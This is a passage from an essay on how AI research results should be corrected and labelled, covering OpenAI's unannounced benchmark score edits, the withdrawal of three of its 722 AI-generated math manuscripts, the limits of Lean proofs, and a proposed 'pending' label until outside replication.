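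Chen's rule would have settled most of the argument. With a dated note beside each number, readers could have seen whether OpenAI had switched model versions, fixed a mistake or picked a better run. Without one, they could only guess at the motive, and would have had no old numbers to compare if the Internet Archive hadn't saved the page. (Before publication, OpenAI also changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9%. Those match two of ARC Prize's adapter runs, at different effort settings.)

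### What an announced correction adds

In March 2026 METR announced a fix to how it calculates time horizons, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Someone who had quoted a horizon of 10 hours for a recent model could learn from the announcement that the correct figure might be as low as 8 hours, and then look up the new estimate. The Astra edits were mostly smaller, but anyone who had quoted an old number had no way to learn that it was out of date.

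OpenAI has also publicly retracted its recommendation that developers replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. If a model solved 60% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, that result still stands, but it is now weaker evidence of the model's ability to program. A careful writer would keep the score and add that OpenAI no longer recommends the test.

An open correction should give the old value, the new value, the date and the reason, and list the other results it affects. It should also leave the old version where people can find it. This takes an operator a few minutes. The operator may dislike drawing attention to a mistake that most readers would have missed, but an open correction saves honest operators from the suspicion that OpenAI attracted in September.

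### The 722 manuscripts

A month later OpenAI handled errors much more openly. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Each withdrawn manuscript now carries a notice explaining the gap. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

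Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If an internal audit found the problems, readers can learn little from the withdrawals about how much outside checking has taken place.

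The best evidence for many of the manuscripts is a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. If the whole proof passes, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, regardless of any conflict of interest the author has.

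A Lean check doesn't establish that the formal theorem means what the paper says in ordinary language. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula can look familiar and mean something else. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof, which triggers a warning, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. A reader can have Lean list every axiom a proof uses, but a person still has to read the definitions to check what the theorem means.

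OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a translation into Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If both are right, the code supports the theorem but the argument in the paper still needs its own check, so "partly confirmed" describes the result well.

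Lean also can't be used to determine who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they were right, OpenAI would have seriously wronged them, but that would not affect whether the theorem is true.

By 29 November, according to Infobae, about 42% of the main results in the October release had been formalised in Lean. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that the unformalised ones may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that the panel of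 mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings when they came out.

The manuscripts in the batch need different labels. Three are withdrawn and at least 14 are corrected. Those with a Lean proof need somebody to compare the formal theorem with the paper, and most of the rest are pending. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts on the first day, or 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because so few people had read the others.

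The three withdrawals also show that a result is no more secure than the results it depends on. In the two dependent papers, every step could have been right except the one taken from elsewhere. An author who cites a manuscript without a Lean proof should check which other manuscripts it relies on.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of the problems. The failures matter a great deal to a claim about how good the model is at mathematics, though they don't weaken a correct proof. OpenAI said how many problems it had tried but, according to Scientific American, did not release the prompts. Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

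On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. The result is only claimed, and can't become pending until OpenAI lets outsiders read the proof.

Checking the rest will take a long time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This was good advice, because mathematicians could then have started with the results most likely to be right.

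### Fast fields and small teams

Some researchers will object that almost everything in AI would be "pending" under these rules. Companies replace their models within months, so a result may be out of date before anyone repeats the test. The label could also hurt small teams and lone researchers more, because other people are less likely to test their claims than a famous company's, and may never do so.

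The objection is right about the imbalance. Memon and colleagues found that well-known papers attract more attention when something goes wrong with them, and they probably attract more replication attempts too. A lone researcher's sound result could stay pending for years only because nobody cared enough to check it. Funders and employers who counted "pending" against researchers would be punishing them for being little known.

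But dropping the label would help large companies more. Without it, readers fall back on reputation, which newcomers lack. If everyone uses the label, an OpenAI launch post and an independent researcher's preprint both carry it until an outsider has tested them.

The "pending" label is also more useful with a few words about what an outsider could check. "Pending, with all transcripts and code released" describes much stronger work than "pending, with a score and a graph". If the provider has withdrawn the model, anyone citing the result should say that nobody tested it and that it can no longer be tested. This is still fair to the researcher, who had no control over the withdrawal.

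A result that is still awaiting replication can be used when a mistake would be easy to undo. A programmer can try the memory tool in an afternoon and remove it if it fails, so there is no reason to wait. But a regulator who wants to base a safety rule on the same result has reason to wait for a replication, because undoing the mistake could take years.
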